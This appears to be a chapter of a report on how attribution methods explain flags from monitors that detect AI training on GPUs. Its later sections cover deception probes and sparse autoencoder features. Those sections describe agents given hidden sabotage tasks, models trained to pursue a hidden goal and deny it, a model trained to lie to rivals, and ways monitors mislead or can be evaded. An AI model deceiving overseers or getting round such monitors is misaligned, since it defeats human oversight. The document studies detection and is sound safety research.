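The way engineers prepare the data can also change an attribution. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment that kept a classifier fixed and sorted one of its features, age, into bands. Depending on the condition, the predicted class changed in 0.8% to 5.8% of cases. In 45% to 94% of cases, the class stayed the same but the SHAP attribution changed substantially. For the version of SHAP in this test, banding is equivalent to explaining the original model with age rounded in both the case and the comparison group, so someone who reads the attribution as a statement about exact age would miss the difference.

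### Repeating the calculation

LIME appeared less affected by the banding, but mainly because its results were noisy. In four of the six conditions, the change in LIME's attribution for age was no larger than its normal variation between runs. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP across repeated runs. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* also found SHAP more stable in its own test. An overseer who receives a single LIME explanation should ask for the calculation to be repeated.

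More samples can reduce that noise, but they cannot stop rankings from changing when engineers refit the monitor. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives the example of a credit model that uses two strongly correlated features, income and the debt-to-income ratio. Over 20 refits with different random seeds, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half. The paper also surveys 77 public datasets and finds unstable rankings in 68% of them. It is the work of independent researchers. A computer has checked the proofs, but the formulas rest on simplified assumptions about how models use features.

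Each of those rankings can be correct for the model it describes, because refitting produces a different model. The instability undermines general claims such as "training is recognisable mainly by mean power draw", since another equally accurate monitor might rely on the median, but it does not invalidate an attribution for a flag from one fixed monitor. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging over at least 25 refitted models and reporting ties between features that the average cannot separate. The average suits general claims but does not explain the particular model that raised the flag.

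### A ranking from a different model

Rahman and Tajdari's paper shows that an explanation can come from the wrong model. All their headline results come from a random forest, but they calculated gain-based feature importance from a separate model, built with the XGBoost software, that came a close second in their comparison. The figure they cite for these importances actually shows detection rates for evasion strategies. Correcting the figure would still not explain the random forest's flags, because the chart would describe the XGBoost model.

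The two models are almost equally accurate, at 98.21% and 98.14%, and Rahman and Tajdari reasonably conclude that their main findings do not depend on the type of classifier. That holds for accuracy, but equally accurate models can use different features. XGBoost uses boosting, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Once the early trees have used mean power, median power adds little. In a random forest, the trees are fitted separately using random selections of features, so importance is spread more evenly across similar features. Caraker and colleagues derive that, in boosted models, the leading feature's importance exceeds its near-duplicate's by a factor of 1/(1 − *ρ*²), where *ρ* is their correlation. The factor is about five at a correlation of 0.9.

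Another mismatch is that the version Rahman and Tajdari describe for deployment has two stages. The first forest uses all the features to decide whether the work is AI. The second decides between training and inference without the absolute levels of power, memory use and clock speed, which the researchers removed so that an evader could not simply imitate the levels of permitted work. In the running case, the operator admits that the GPU was running a model, so the second stage would be the one that matters. If a chart ranked mean power first, it would be ranking a feature that this stage does not use.

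### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought the raw numbers from different methods were not directly comparable. The data scientists counted it as disagreement when methods gave different top features, ranked features in a different order, or gave a feature opposite signs.

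The researchers then compared six methods on tabular data, text and images. For a neural network that predicted reoffending from seven features, they correlated each pair of methods' rankings of those features for the same defendant. Ten of the 15 pairs had negative correlations for several defendants, so one ranking tended to reverse the other. The methods disagreed more on news text, where most pairs placed fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values with a weighted linear fit, ranked regions very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. But two methods based on gradients, the slopes of the model's output, had a correlation of 0.001 when they ranked individual pixels.

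Some of this disagreement arises even when both methods are correct. Suppose that a GPU's power draw is far above average, and that the monitor's score has levelled off at that power draw. LIME will give power a coefficient near zero, because small changes in power do not affect the score, but power's Shapley value will be large, because the score is far above that of a typical GPU. Sarpong and Commey therefore consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting explanations is right.

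When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting feature-importance explanations, in 86% of responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know how to decide. In a dispute over a flag, each side could choose the method that suits its case. The verifier's analyst could try six methods and present the one that ranks power draw as the most important feature, and the operator's expert could do the same to find one that ranks a faulty sensor first. Choosing the method and its settings before anyone sees the flagged case would prevent this.

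*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) observes that agreement between methods does not by itself establish that either one describes the model faithfully. LIME and KernelSHAP, for example, both alter the input and fit a linear model to the results, so they can share the same errors.

### What a single number cannot show

The fact that power draw added 0.5 to a score does not imply that drawing slightly less power would have lowered it, as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in PNAS in 2024). An operator who sees the 0.5 will probably assume that it does.

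A monitor with one feature shows why. That feature gets the whole difference between the flagged score and the average score as its attribution. If two monitors that use only power both score the flagged GPU at 0.9 and average 0.4 over the comparison group, power has an attribution of 0.5 in each. But near the flagged reading, one monitor's score may rise with power while the other's falls, as long as their scores at other readings bring both averages to 0.4.

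The theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the score and the comparison group's average. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Interventional Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slope along a path from a reference point to the case.

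Suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide which of two behaviours a model shows when one feature changes a little, such as whether its output rises or falls. For each behaviour, there is a rate at which the decision is right in the worst case, meaning for the model that is hardest to judge correctly. The theorem shows that for any complete and linear attribution method, and any decision rule, these two rates add up to at most 1, which tossing a coin also achieves.

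The result requires that the feature can vary continuously around its flagged value and that the comparison group includes values beyond the small changes in question. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the behaviours in question with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, as neural networks of reasonable size can. The user must also know nothing else about the model, because the guarantee covers the whole class. A random forest's output changes in steps, so it does not meet the richness condition as stated, but the two monitors with one feature could both be forests. The theorem does not cover conditional Shapley values, which are not linear in this sense, but they are hardly a safer guide because they can credit a reading the model does not use.

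The theorem concerns worst cases, which might be rare in practice. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance in almost every test. Simpler local methods, including LIME and plain gradients, did much better on some of the tabular data, but none did well on images.

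Several methods can still answer these questions. If the model is linear, all the usual methods recover its behaviour. For a small enough change in a feature, the gradient is reliable. For larger changes, an analyst can change the feature, run the model again and compare the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs are enough to tell whether a model is sensitive to a group of ten features, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. The estimate assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change, and a forest has no such limit. But a forest has a finite list of cut-offs for each feature, so an analyst can test a value between each neighbouring pair and find every change in the score exactly.

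### The case for using attributions

Defenders of attributions can accept all these results. Caraker and colleagues say their findings are not a criticism of SHAP, which correctly calculates each model's Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey argue that an attribution has meaning only relative to its assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. An interventional Shapley value for a named model and comparison group is precisely defined, and someone else can recalculate it, apart from any sampling error.

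For each flag, the monitor's team should disclose at least which model and version raised it, what the comparison group was, and how the calculation filled in missing features. If the method uses random samples, the team should also report how much the result varies between runs. The operator's expert could then find a mistake in the calculation or argue for a different comparison group, instead of simply producing a rival list of features.

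Attributions are most useful for debugging, because engineers can check them quickly. The text detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested had learned to treat the string "2026" as a sign of innocence. If an attribution had ranked that string near the top, an engineer could have deleted it from some transcripts, rescored them and confirmed the fault. Checking a wrong lead would have taken a few minutes. But SHAP did poorly in Bilodeau and colleagues' tests, so a feature may be harmful even if it is missing from the top of the list.

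The verifier can use an attribution in the same way. Suppose that, compared with declared prefill, a steady rise in memory use accounts for most of the remaining 0.06. She could ask the operator for the memory logs from those eleven minutes, and her request would be reasonable even if the attribution later proved misleading.

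## Why an important feature need not be a cause

An attribution that ranks memory use first doesn't entitle the verifier to tell the operator that memory use caused the flag, because that could be an answer to any of three questions:

- What moved the score?
- What change would have removed the flag?
- What produced the activity that the monitor flagged?

At best, an attribution explains the model's score. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, a post from a research group on causality in healthcare AI, gives the hypothetical example of a model that flags a patient for sepsis and a tool that lists low blood pressure as the leading factor. The tool has shown only that the model used blood pressure. A doctor will be tempted to conclude that sepsis made the patient's blood pressure fall, which may be true but doesn't follow from the tool's output.

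In the running case, a high power draw raises the score, but the power draw is high because of the work on the chip. If the operator capped the power of a GPU that was training, the score might fall while the training continued more slowly. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about medicine, that treating a symptom can change a model's output without affecting the disease.

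### Removing a feature may not remove the flag

Suppose a monitor's score is a simple sum. The baseline is 0.1, high power draw adds 0.35, steady memory use adds 0.25, and high clock speed adds 0.20. The total is 0.9, above the threshold of 0.5.

The attributions here are exact because they are the terms of the sum. But the score is still 0.55 without power's contribution, 0.65 without memory's, and 0.70 without clock speed's, and the system remains flagged in each case. An operator who proved that the power sensor was faulty would discredit the top-ranked feature but would still have to answer the flag.

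No single feature is enough to raise the flag either, since the baseline plus power comes to only 0.45. Any two features are enough, and removing any two clears the flag. Some tools search for sufficient sets like these. ReX, which CHAI describes, highlights the parts of an image that are enough to make a model give its classification. For this monitor, such a tool would have three equally good answers, one for each pair.

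Whether removing a feature would clear the flag also depends on the threshold, which does not appear in the attribution. At a threshold of 0.80, removing any one of the three features would clear it. A regulator with the low threshold and a cloud company with the high one could therefore receive identical attributions for the same GPU, but removing a single feature would clear the flag only for the company. The monitor's team can find out which removals would clear the flag by rescoring the case without each feature and each pair of features. Even 166 features form only 13,695 pairs.

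### A useful sensor that carries no sign of training

A feature can also be important to a monitor without being related to violations. Suppose a monitor must detect when a GPU is training. Sensor A reads the heat of the room plus a training signal, which is 1 when the GPU is training and 0 when it is not. Sensor B reads only the heat. The best monitor computes A minus B, which cancels the heat and leaves the training signal. This monitor is never wrong, and it depends on B even though the room's heat is unrelated to training.

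On average A reads 2.5, B reads 2 and the score is 0.5. The interventional Shapley value of each sensor is its distance from its average, with the sign reversed for B because the monitor subtracts it. Here are two nights on which the GPU was training:

| Room | A | B | Score | Attribution to A | Attribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 4 | 3 | 1 | +1.5 | −1 |
| Cool | 2 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | +1 |

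On the warm night, B appears to count against training. On the cool night, B appears to be the whole reason for the flag, while the only sensor that detects training appears to count against training. B's reading alone would not help anyone guess whether the GPU was training. The attributions correctly describe the monitor's arithmetic, but they are not evidence that cool rooms go with training.

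Statisticians call a feature like B a suppressor variable. It has no statistical relation to the thing being predicted, but it improves the prediction by removing noise from another feature. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyses nearly the same pair of features and derives what each explanation method would output. Haufe and colleagues give the realistic example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to adjust for this rise, and age then looks important.

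Most of the popular explanation methods assign importance to suppressors. Haufe and colleagues list LIME, permutation importance, Integrated Gradients, counterfactual explanations and both versions of SHAP among them. Using a simpler monitor doesn't help, since "A minus B" is about as simple as a formula can be. The usual check on an explanation, deleting the important feature to see whether accuracy falls, doesn't help either. Deleting B would let the room's heat back into the score, so accuracy would fall and B would still appear important.

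A few methods give B no credit. One, called Pattern, reports the covariance between each feature and the monitor's output, which is 0.25 for A and zero for B. But Pattern would have failed on the small monitor in the previous section, which used the power reading and ignored a temperature reading that always matched it. Pattern would have given both readings 0.25.

Whether crediting B is a fault depends on what the reader wants to know. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes a feature's influence on the model's decision from its statistical relation to the target, and argues that only features with that relation should be called important. This rule is sensible for someone who wants to learn what training looks like, but it would be a bad one for an engineer deciding which sensors to maintain, because the monitor fails without B.

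The same ambiguity could seriously mislead an auditor. Suppose a monitor gives heavy weight to the country where a data centre is located. The monitor may be treating some countries as suspect, or it may be correcting for the fact that data centres in hot countries run warmer, in which case removing the feature would make it less fair. The weight fits both explanations, and Haufe and colleagues argue that nobody can tell which is right without knowing how the variables in the data affect one another.

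### When something else stands in for the violation

A confounder, unlike a suppressor, is statistically related to the violation in the data. It influences both the violation and a feature, so the two are correlated even if neither affects the other. A monitor can then score well by detecting the confounder or its traces, but it will fail when either the confounder or the violation occurs without the other.

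Hardware type could easily play this role. Suppose a company trains mostly on its new GPUs and serves customers mostly from its old ones, and engineers record 1,000 training runs and 1,000 inference runs. If 900 of the training runs are on new GPUs and 900 of the inference runs are on old ones, a monitor that detected only the GPU type would be right 90% of the time. At a data centre that serves customers from new GPUs, it would flag every inference run as training. The attribution might rank maximum clock speed first, which sounds like a reasonable sign of training but here only identifies the GPU type.

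The operator's identity could do the same. If most of the known violations came from one company, the monitor might learn to recognize traces of that company's cooling system or power supplies. It could then flag another firm only because that firm had bought similar equipment.

CHAI describes a medical imaging model that correctly identified a brain tumour, but did so based on the part of the scan showing the patient's eyeball. Problems like this led developers to remove eyes and skulls from scans before training their models. A doctor could see at once that the highlighted region was wrong, but a verifier looking at clock speeds cannot tell as quickly whether a highlighted feature is wrong.

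A direct test is to change the suspected confounder and leave everything else alone. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) describes a study of a commercial skin-cancer classifier. The researchers compared results for the same images with and without violet markings, and found that the markings significantly affected how likely the classifier was to call a lesion cancerous. An equivalent test of the GPU monitor would run the same job on both types of hardware and compare the scores.

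### A mechanism and a test

To claim that a signal comes from training, a verifier needs to know how training would produce it and have a test that could have shown the claim to be false. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* provides most of this for the current in a GPU's power cable.

Training repeats three phases. In the forward pass the model processes some examples, in the backward pass the software works out how to adjust each weight, and in the optimiser update it makes the adjustments. Inference has only the forward pass. Gargiulo and Kulp conclude that the update is the most distinctive sign of training. Their coil detects fluctuations in the current, not its steady level, and the update appears as a brief quiet spell between noisier phases.

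To test this, they recorded 17 language models doing both training and inference, keeping each model's batch size and text length the same for both tasks. This rules out the choice of model and the batch size as confounders. On models it had not seen, the classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also compared the phases directly in 510 recordings and found that the phases' frequencies differed most clearly below 200 Hz.

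The most informative test was a detection rule based on the mechanism. The rule flags a quiet spell that is deep compared with the rest of the recording and consists mainly of low frequencies, which distinguishes it from an idle GPU. Gargiulo and Kulp applied it to disguised training runs in which the update took up about 1% of each five-second recording. A classifier hardened against other disguises caught 48% to 88% of these runs, and adding the rule raised that to 98% to 100%. If the update did not produce the quiet spell, a rule that detects only that spell should not have helped.

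Other parts of the account are inferences. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that the update is quiet because memory bandwidth limits it, but they do not report measuring this. They also list no run that performed the forward and backward passes but skipped the update, which would show whether the quiet spell disappears. They chose the rule's threshold so that it added no false alarms on the recordings used to set it, but it did add some on held-out recordings. The rule's success also does not prove that the original classifier relies on the update, because the classifier averages over the whole recording and a high score could have other sources.

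Two limits of the study matter for the flagged GPU. All the recordings came from one H200, so the study could not test whether hardware type is a confounder. The study also covered only the prefill stage of inference. Memory bandwidth limits decode too, so if the bandwidth explanation is right, a GPU that alternates between processing long documents and generating short answers might also produce quiet spells. The verifier could ask the operator to rerun that night's batch of long documents with her coil in place, then check whether the rule fires.

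### Learning causes from the monitor's outputs

An auditor may be unable to run experiments like these. Sani and colleagues propose learning causes from observation instead. Their method needs only the model's outputs and a table of features that people understand, which for a GPU monitor might include job type, hardware type and document length.

The FCI algorithm starts by linking every pair of variables. It then deletes the link between any two that are statistically independent, either outright or once other variables are held fixed. The pattern of deletions sometimes reveals the direction of the remaining links. The auditor also specifies that the output cannot cause the features. For each feature still linked to the output, FCI returns one of three results: the feature is a cause of the output, the feature and the output share a hidden common cause, or there is too little evidence to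 tell which.

Sani and colleagues first tried this on 5,000 artificial images of bars, circles and rectangles. Vertical bars and circles made a simulated response more likely. Rectangles did not, but they tended to appear alongside circles. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the response, then left circles out of the table they analyzed with FCI, as a real auditor might. FCI correctly identified vertical bars as a possible cause of the network's output, and rectangles as linked to it only through something missing from the table. An ordinary importance ranking could have ranked the rectangles as important.

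The researchers then applied the method to a network that classified birds. The method identified wing shape and wing pattern as causes most consistently across 50 resampled datasets. LIME and SHAP highlighted areas of the bird's body, so they could not distinguish shape from pattern, since both are on the wing. But no one knew the true causes of this network's classifications, so the researchers could judge the result only by whether it seemed plausible.

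FCI assumes that influences never cancel exactly, so it treats two independent variables as having no effect on each other. Sensor B breaks that assumption. Its reading affects the score, but the heat in A cancels the effect, leaving the reading and the score independent. FCI would therefore delete the link and report that B does not affect the monitor, even though tampering with B would change the score. FCI also describes a model's behaviour in general and does not explain a particular flag.

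### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation most directly describes what would have removed a flag. It gives the smallest change to the case that would have brought the score down to the threshold. For the monitor that adds three features, this would mean changing more than one of them or changing one by more than its whole contribution. An operator would find that more useful than a ranking of features.

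A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the monitor's inputs, and there may be no way to make that change in the world. Suppose the monitor that computes A minus B has a threshold of 0.5, and the readings are 4 and 3. The nearest case without a flag has A at 3.75 and B at 3.25. An operator might take this as advice to warm the room, but that would raise both readings equally and leave the score at 1. Raising B alone would require interfering with the sensor. Wilming and colleagues prove that, for their version of the problem, the nearest counterfactual always changes the suppressor (B in this example) if the two features' noise is correlated.

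Recommending changes that would work in the world requires a causal model of how the features affect each other. Haufe and colleagues cite a proof that such recommendations generally require perfect knowledge of that model, which observation alone cannot provide. Giving counterfactuals to operators would also help them evade the monitor.

Explanations are more useful to an auditor who is examining the monitor rather than the GPU. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies an auditor who can send cases to a hidden model and receive a decision and an explanation for each. The auditor wants to know whether the model is sensitive to some feature, meaning that changing this feature alone can change a decision.

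Without explanations, the auditor can try random pairs of cases that differ only in that feature. If the feature changes the decision in 1% of pairs, about 300 pairs give a 95% chance of finding at least one where it does. If the model is linear, one query that returns a counterfactual explanation is enough. The shortest route to the decision boundary follows the direction of the model's weights, so a feature that stays the same in the counterfactual has a weight of zero. In the example above, A fell by 0.25 and B rose by 0.25, so the monitor gives them equal and opposite weights.

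Other explanations help less reliably. An anchor describes a region around the case in which the decision stays the same. In the worst case, it gives the auditor no information beyond the decision itself, though typical anchors cut the number of queries by more than half in one of Yadav and colleagues' experiments. For a decision tree, the explanation is the path the case took through it. On an income dataset, their method needed an average of ten queries to audit a tree with 1,158 nodes, compared with 160 for random testing. These results cover single trees, and a forest like Rahman and Tajdari's would return 400 paths for each case.

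All of this assumes that whoever holds the model answers honestly. If the answers come from a different model, no set of queries will reveal this, and Yadav and colleagues suggest giving the model to a trusted third party. If only the explanations are false, the auditor can check that a counterfactual gets a different decision, but checking that no closer counterfactual exists can be very hard. Even honest answers describe only the model. An audit of the A-minus-B monitor would correctly find it sensitive to B, but the auditor might wrongly conclude that warm rooms distort its flags.

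### Sorting alerts without knowing causes

A regulator with many alerts to review may not need to know their causes. If attributions tend to differ between true and false alerts, they can help her decide which alerts to investigate first, just as a doctor can use a symptom without knowing what produces it.

Chen and Hybinette (2026) make a claim of this kind in *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution*. India's securities regulator had accused a trading operation of pushing an index of bank shares up or down for a few minutes to profit from options on it, and named the days. Chen and Hybinette trained an autoencoder on prices from 2022. This kind of network learns to reconstruct its input and does badly on unusual data. They set its alert thresholds on data from 2023 and tested it on 209 trading days in 2024. It raised alerts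 on 41 of them, including all ten that the regulator had named.

If the regulator was right, at least 24% of the alerts were correct. The share may be higher, because the regulator closely examined only the 30 most profitable days and nobody has established that the other days were clean. The order naming the days is also interim and contested. Still, narrowing 209 days to 41 while keeping all ten that the order named is useful.

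The autoencoder raised the alerts without using the attributions, which are Shapley values that Chen and Hybinette calculated afterwards. They found that the 31 unconfirmed alerts had almost the same mix of attributions as the ten named days, with an average cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means identical proportions. They read this as consistent with manipulation that the regulator had not listed, and say that the attributions give regulators an explanation they can act on.

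If the confirmed and unconfirmed alerts have similar attributions, auditors cannot use the attributions to tell them apart. High similarity also means less here because there are only three features and none of the values can be negative. A day whose attribution was split equally among the three would have a similarity of about 0.96 to the average alert. Chen and Hybinette acknowledge that the shared profile could belong to extreme days in general. They calculated attributions only for days with alerts, so the profile cannot be compared with that of ordinary volatile days. The two highest-scoring unconfirmed alerts fell on 4 and 5 June 2024, when India's election results came out, and auditors cannot tell from the attributions whether anyone was also manipulating the market.

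The attributions may be more useful to the detector's developers. The feature designed to capture the manipulation was the speed at which an option's sensitivity to the index changes. It received 20.5% of the attribution, the smallest share of the three features, while option price and implied volatility received about 40% each. This suggests that the detector may be reacting more to turbulent days than to the manipulation, and the developers could check by refitting it without the speed feature.

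In a second part of the study, Chen and Hybinette tested a score that a regulator could use instead. For an American case about thinly traded shares, they scored each day by how closely the price followed the pattern of the alleged scheme, rising over ten minutes and falling back within five. The score ranked the alleged days above the others with an AUROC of 0.91 for one share and 0.81 for another. On one of the days it peaked at 14:33, the minute when the selling began, according to the complaint. An investigator can pull the trades for that minute, but she could not tell from "40% option price" which trades to examine.

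Attributions could still help sort alerts in other settings, and it is easy to measure whether they do. Suppose that, among past flags that investigators resolved, memory use ranked first in the attribution for 60% of the real violations and 15% of the false alarms. If memory use also ranked first for a new flag, the odds that the flag was right would be four times higher, which would raise a probability of 3% to about 11%. The verifier would not need to know why this pattern held, but she would have to measure it again whenever operators changed their hardware or learned what she was looking for. Under a new treaty, however, she would have no resolved violations to count. She would have to stage some, and the pattern she found might then reflect how she had staged them.

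## Explanations from inside the model, and tests by intervention

The explanations described so far use only a monitor's inputs and score. When the monitor is a neural network, or a probe that reads one, engineers can also look at the internal activity behind a flag and change it to see what happens. The parts they find often have names such as "deception", which describe the examples used to find them. A part can fit its name well without affecting what the model does, even though "deception" sounds more like a reason than "mean power draw" does.

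### What a deception probe learns

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained probes with pairs of instructions. They took about 200 simple statements, such as one about the size of the blue whale, and inserted each as a language model's reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. They averaged the activations at one layer over the reply, leaving out the last five tokens (words or pieces of words) so that the probe could not learn from whether the statement turned out to be true. They then trained a logistic regression to tell the two sets of activations apart.

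The reply was the same in both cases, so the probe learned to detect which instruction preceded the reply. A flag means the activations resemble those of a model told to play a deceptive person. Anyone who calls the probe a deception detector assumes that a model that lies without such an instruction has similar activations.

To find which training choices mattered most, the researchers trained 2,000 probes with different instruction pairs, statements, layers and token selections. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in the probes' AUROC, the layer for 2.7% and the set of statements for 2.5%. On a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0%.

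Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than particular subject matter. The figures do show that subject matter has little effect, but they would look the same if the probes detected role-play. The standard probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer from a model instructed to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. A probe trained on instructions about outright lies correctly did not flag that answer.

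Over ten test sets, the standard pair had an average AUROC of 0.689. Choosing the best pair for each test set raised this to 0.797, but the researchers made that choice after seeing the results. They also built artificial test sets for 16 kinds of deception, and the probe designed for a given kind was among the three best at detecting it in only eight cases. An overseer who receives a "deception" flag should therefore ask to read the two instructions, because they describe what the probe detects more closely than the label does.

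### When a probe does worse than chance

On one of those test sets, in which models lie under pressure about facts they know, the standard probe's AUROC was 0.374. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that the choice of training examples can produce an AUROC below 0.5, so such a result does not prove that the model has learned to hide the truth.

In Jayabahu's experimental game, the prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. Suppose engineers train a truth probe only on conversations with allies. The correct answer then always matches the bit, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing, so nothing in the training data determines whether the probe learns to read the bit or the answer. With a rival, the correct answer is the opposite of the bit. A probe that had learned to read the answer would therefore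 rank those conversations in reverse, and its AUROC would fall towards zero even if the model hid nothing.

One model, trained with rewards to play the game, lied to rivals in every test conversation. The probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on those conversations. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the activations still encoded the truth.

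The better probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled conversations with rivals. A company may have no such examples for a model that nobody has yet caught lying. The prompt also stated the bit, so the probe may only have read a stored copy. In a harder version, a model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, and a probe trained on both groups still recovered it, though only in the later layers. Jayabahu does not claim that aliasing explains the 0.374 or any other published failure.

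The study also found that two probes can both pass validation and then give nearly opposite results. Each was perfect on new conversations with allies, but on the same conversations with rivals, the probe fitted on the prompt under test had an AUROC of 0.080 and the probe fitted on a different prompt had one of 0.986. An auditor who sees a monitor's readings change after a model update should therefore ask whether the team also refitted the probe, because the change may be in the probe and not in the model.

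### Probes that detect sabotage

The best evidence for probes comes from *Telling FIBS*, by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026). They trained probes on FIBS, a dataset of 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of examples. Their label, which is narrower than "deception", marks whether the model's final reply contains a statement the model believes to be false, whatever the statement's purpose.

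In most of the transcripts, a model gives an answer and then replies "yes" or "no" to a follow-up question, such as whether it answered accurately. Either reply may be honest or deceptive, and all four combinations occur. "Yes" is a lie after a deceptive answer and the truth after an honest one, so a probe cannot learn the label from the word "yes" alone or from the first answer alone. This removes some of the ambiguity that misled the probe in Jayabahu's game.

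The researchers tested the probes on AI agents instructed to pursue a hidden side task while doing ordinary work. After each action, they inserted a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and compared the probe's scores for the inserted answers "no" and "yes". The best probes reached AUROCs of 98.7% and 98.0% on two collections of these tasks. The strongest language-model monitors that saw only the agents' actions reached 97.7% and 97.6%, but cost much more to run. Commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI did worse as monitors only because their providers blocked many of the requests. The researchers set their alarm thresholds on the test data and say that false positives may be a problem in real use.

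They also trained or obtained eight models that pursue a hidden goal and deny it. A denial of the same goal can be a lie from one model and honest from another, so a monitor that reads only the text cannot tell them apart. For five of the eight models, the probe separated lies from honest denials with an AUROC between 90.4% and 99.7%. But a simpler method did about as well, with a median AUROC of 91.3% against 90.8% for the probe. It compared the probabilities that the model gave to admitting and denying a lie.

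One of the eight had learned to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud company, but to behave normally with free users. With enterprise customers, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials of this goal at a 2% false-positive rate. With free users, it flagged only 2% of such denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in its free-tier role the model may not "believe" that it has the goal. An auditor who questioned the model only as a free user would have seen almost no flags, even though the probe worked well with enterprise customers.

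A flag from one of these probes can still help a reviewer more than the word "deception" would. It identifies an action and a question about that action, so she can check the agent's logs to see whether "no" was the true answer.

### How internal features get their names

A probe scores one property that engineers chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits a model's internal state into parts without a list of properties to look for. It is a small neural network that learns a dictionary of directions, which researchers call features, and approximates each state as a sum of a few of them:

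*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *h* is the list of activations, *dᵢ* is the direction of feature *i*, and *fᵢ* is how active that feature is. Nearly all the *fᵢ* are zero. One SAE in an audit described below turns 4,096 activations into at most four active features from a dictionary of 8,192.

Those features have numbers rather than names, so someone has to label them. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a common method, in which a language model receives ten documents that activate the feature and ten that do not, then writes a description of what activates it. These descriptions tend to be too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the sample follows "Hello", the description will probably omit that condition, and checking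 it against the same sample will not reveal the error. In an informal test, about half the descriptions were almost perfect and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

A label may not be unique to one feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) found only 235 different labels among 722 features that experts had labelled by hand. Of those features, 101 had the label "plural nouns".

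SAE features are often named for deception based on the same kind of contrast that instruction-pair probes use. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) picks out the two features in each layer that differ most between truthful and deceptive instructions and calls them "deception-associated". These features may not respond to other lies. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) checked features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" while models lied in a game, and most of them stayed inactive in most of the examples. A reviewer should not treat an inactive "deception" feature as evidence of honesty. SAEs also do not clearly improve detection. In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), probes on SAE features generally did no better than probes on raw activations.

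### Removing a feature and measuring the change

An intervention can show whether a model uses a feature. In ablation, an analyst runs the model on a case, then runs it again while subtracting the feature's contribution, *fᵢdᵢ*, from the activations at one layer. The later layers use the altered activations, and the analyst measures how much the output changes. In patching, the analyst instead replaces the feature's value with its value from another case. Both methods require a control, because almost any edit to a model's activations may change its output a little.

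A test of a probe can measure two outputs, the probe's score and the model's behaviour. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They told the model Gemma 2 9B to give wrong answers to true-or-false questions, and examined a probe for truth. They ranked SAE features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

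Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many the researchers removed. Removing the same number that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The features that ranked high only for the probe had the largest effect on the probe's reading. An explanation that lists those features may describe the flag accurately but reveals little about why the model answered as it did.

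Even the features that ranked high on both lists were not "lying features". Removing 16 of them made the model say "false" more often but did not make it more honest. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "true" to "false", only four changed the other way, and accuracy did not improve. The result was similar in Jayabahu's game, where adding the direction of the perfect truth probe to the activations of the model that always lied made at most two of 1,000 answers truthful.

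*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) uses a different control, removing a direction that has already failed validation. If removing this direction also changed the model's behaviour, the edit would probably be disturbing the model in general.

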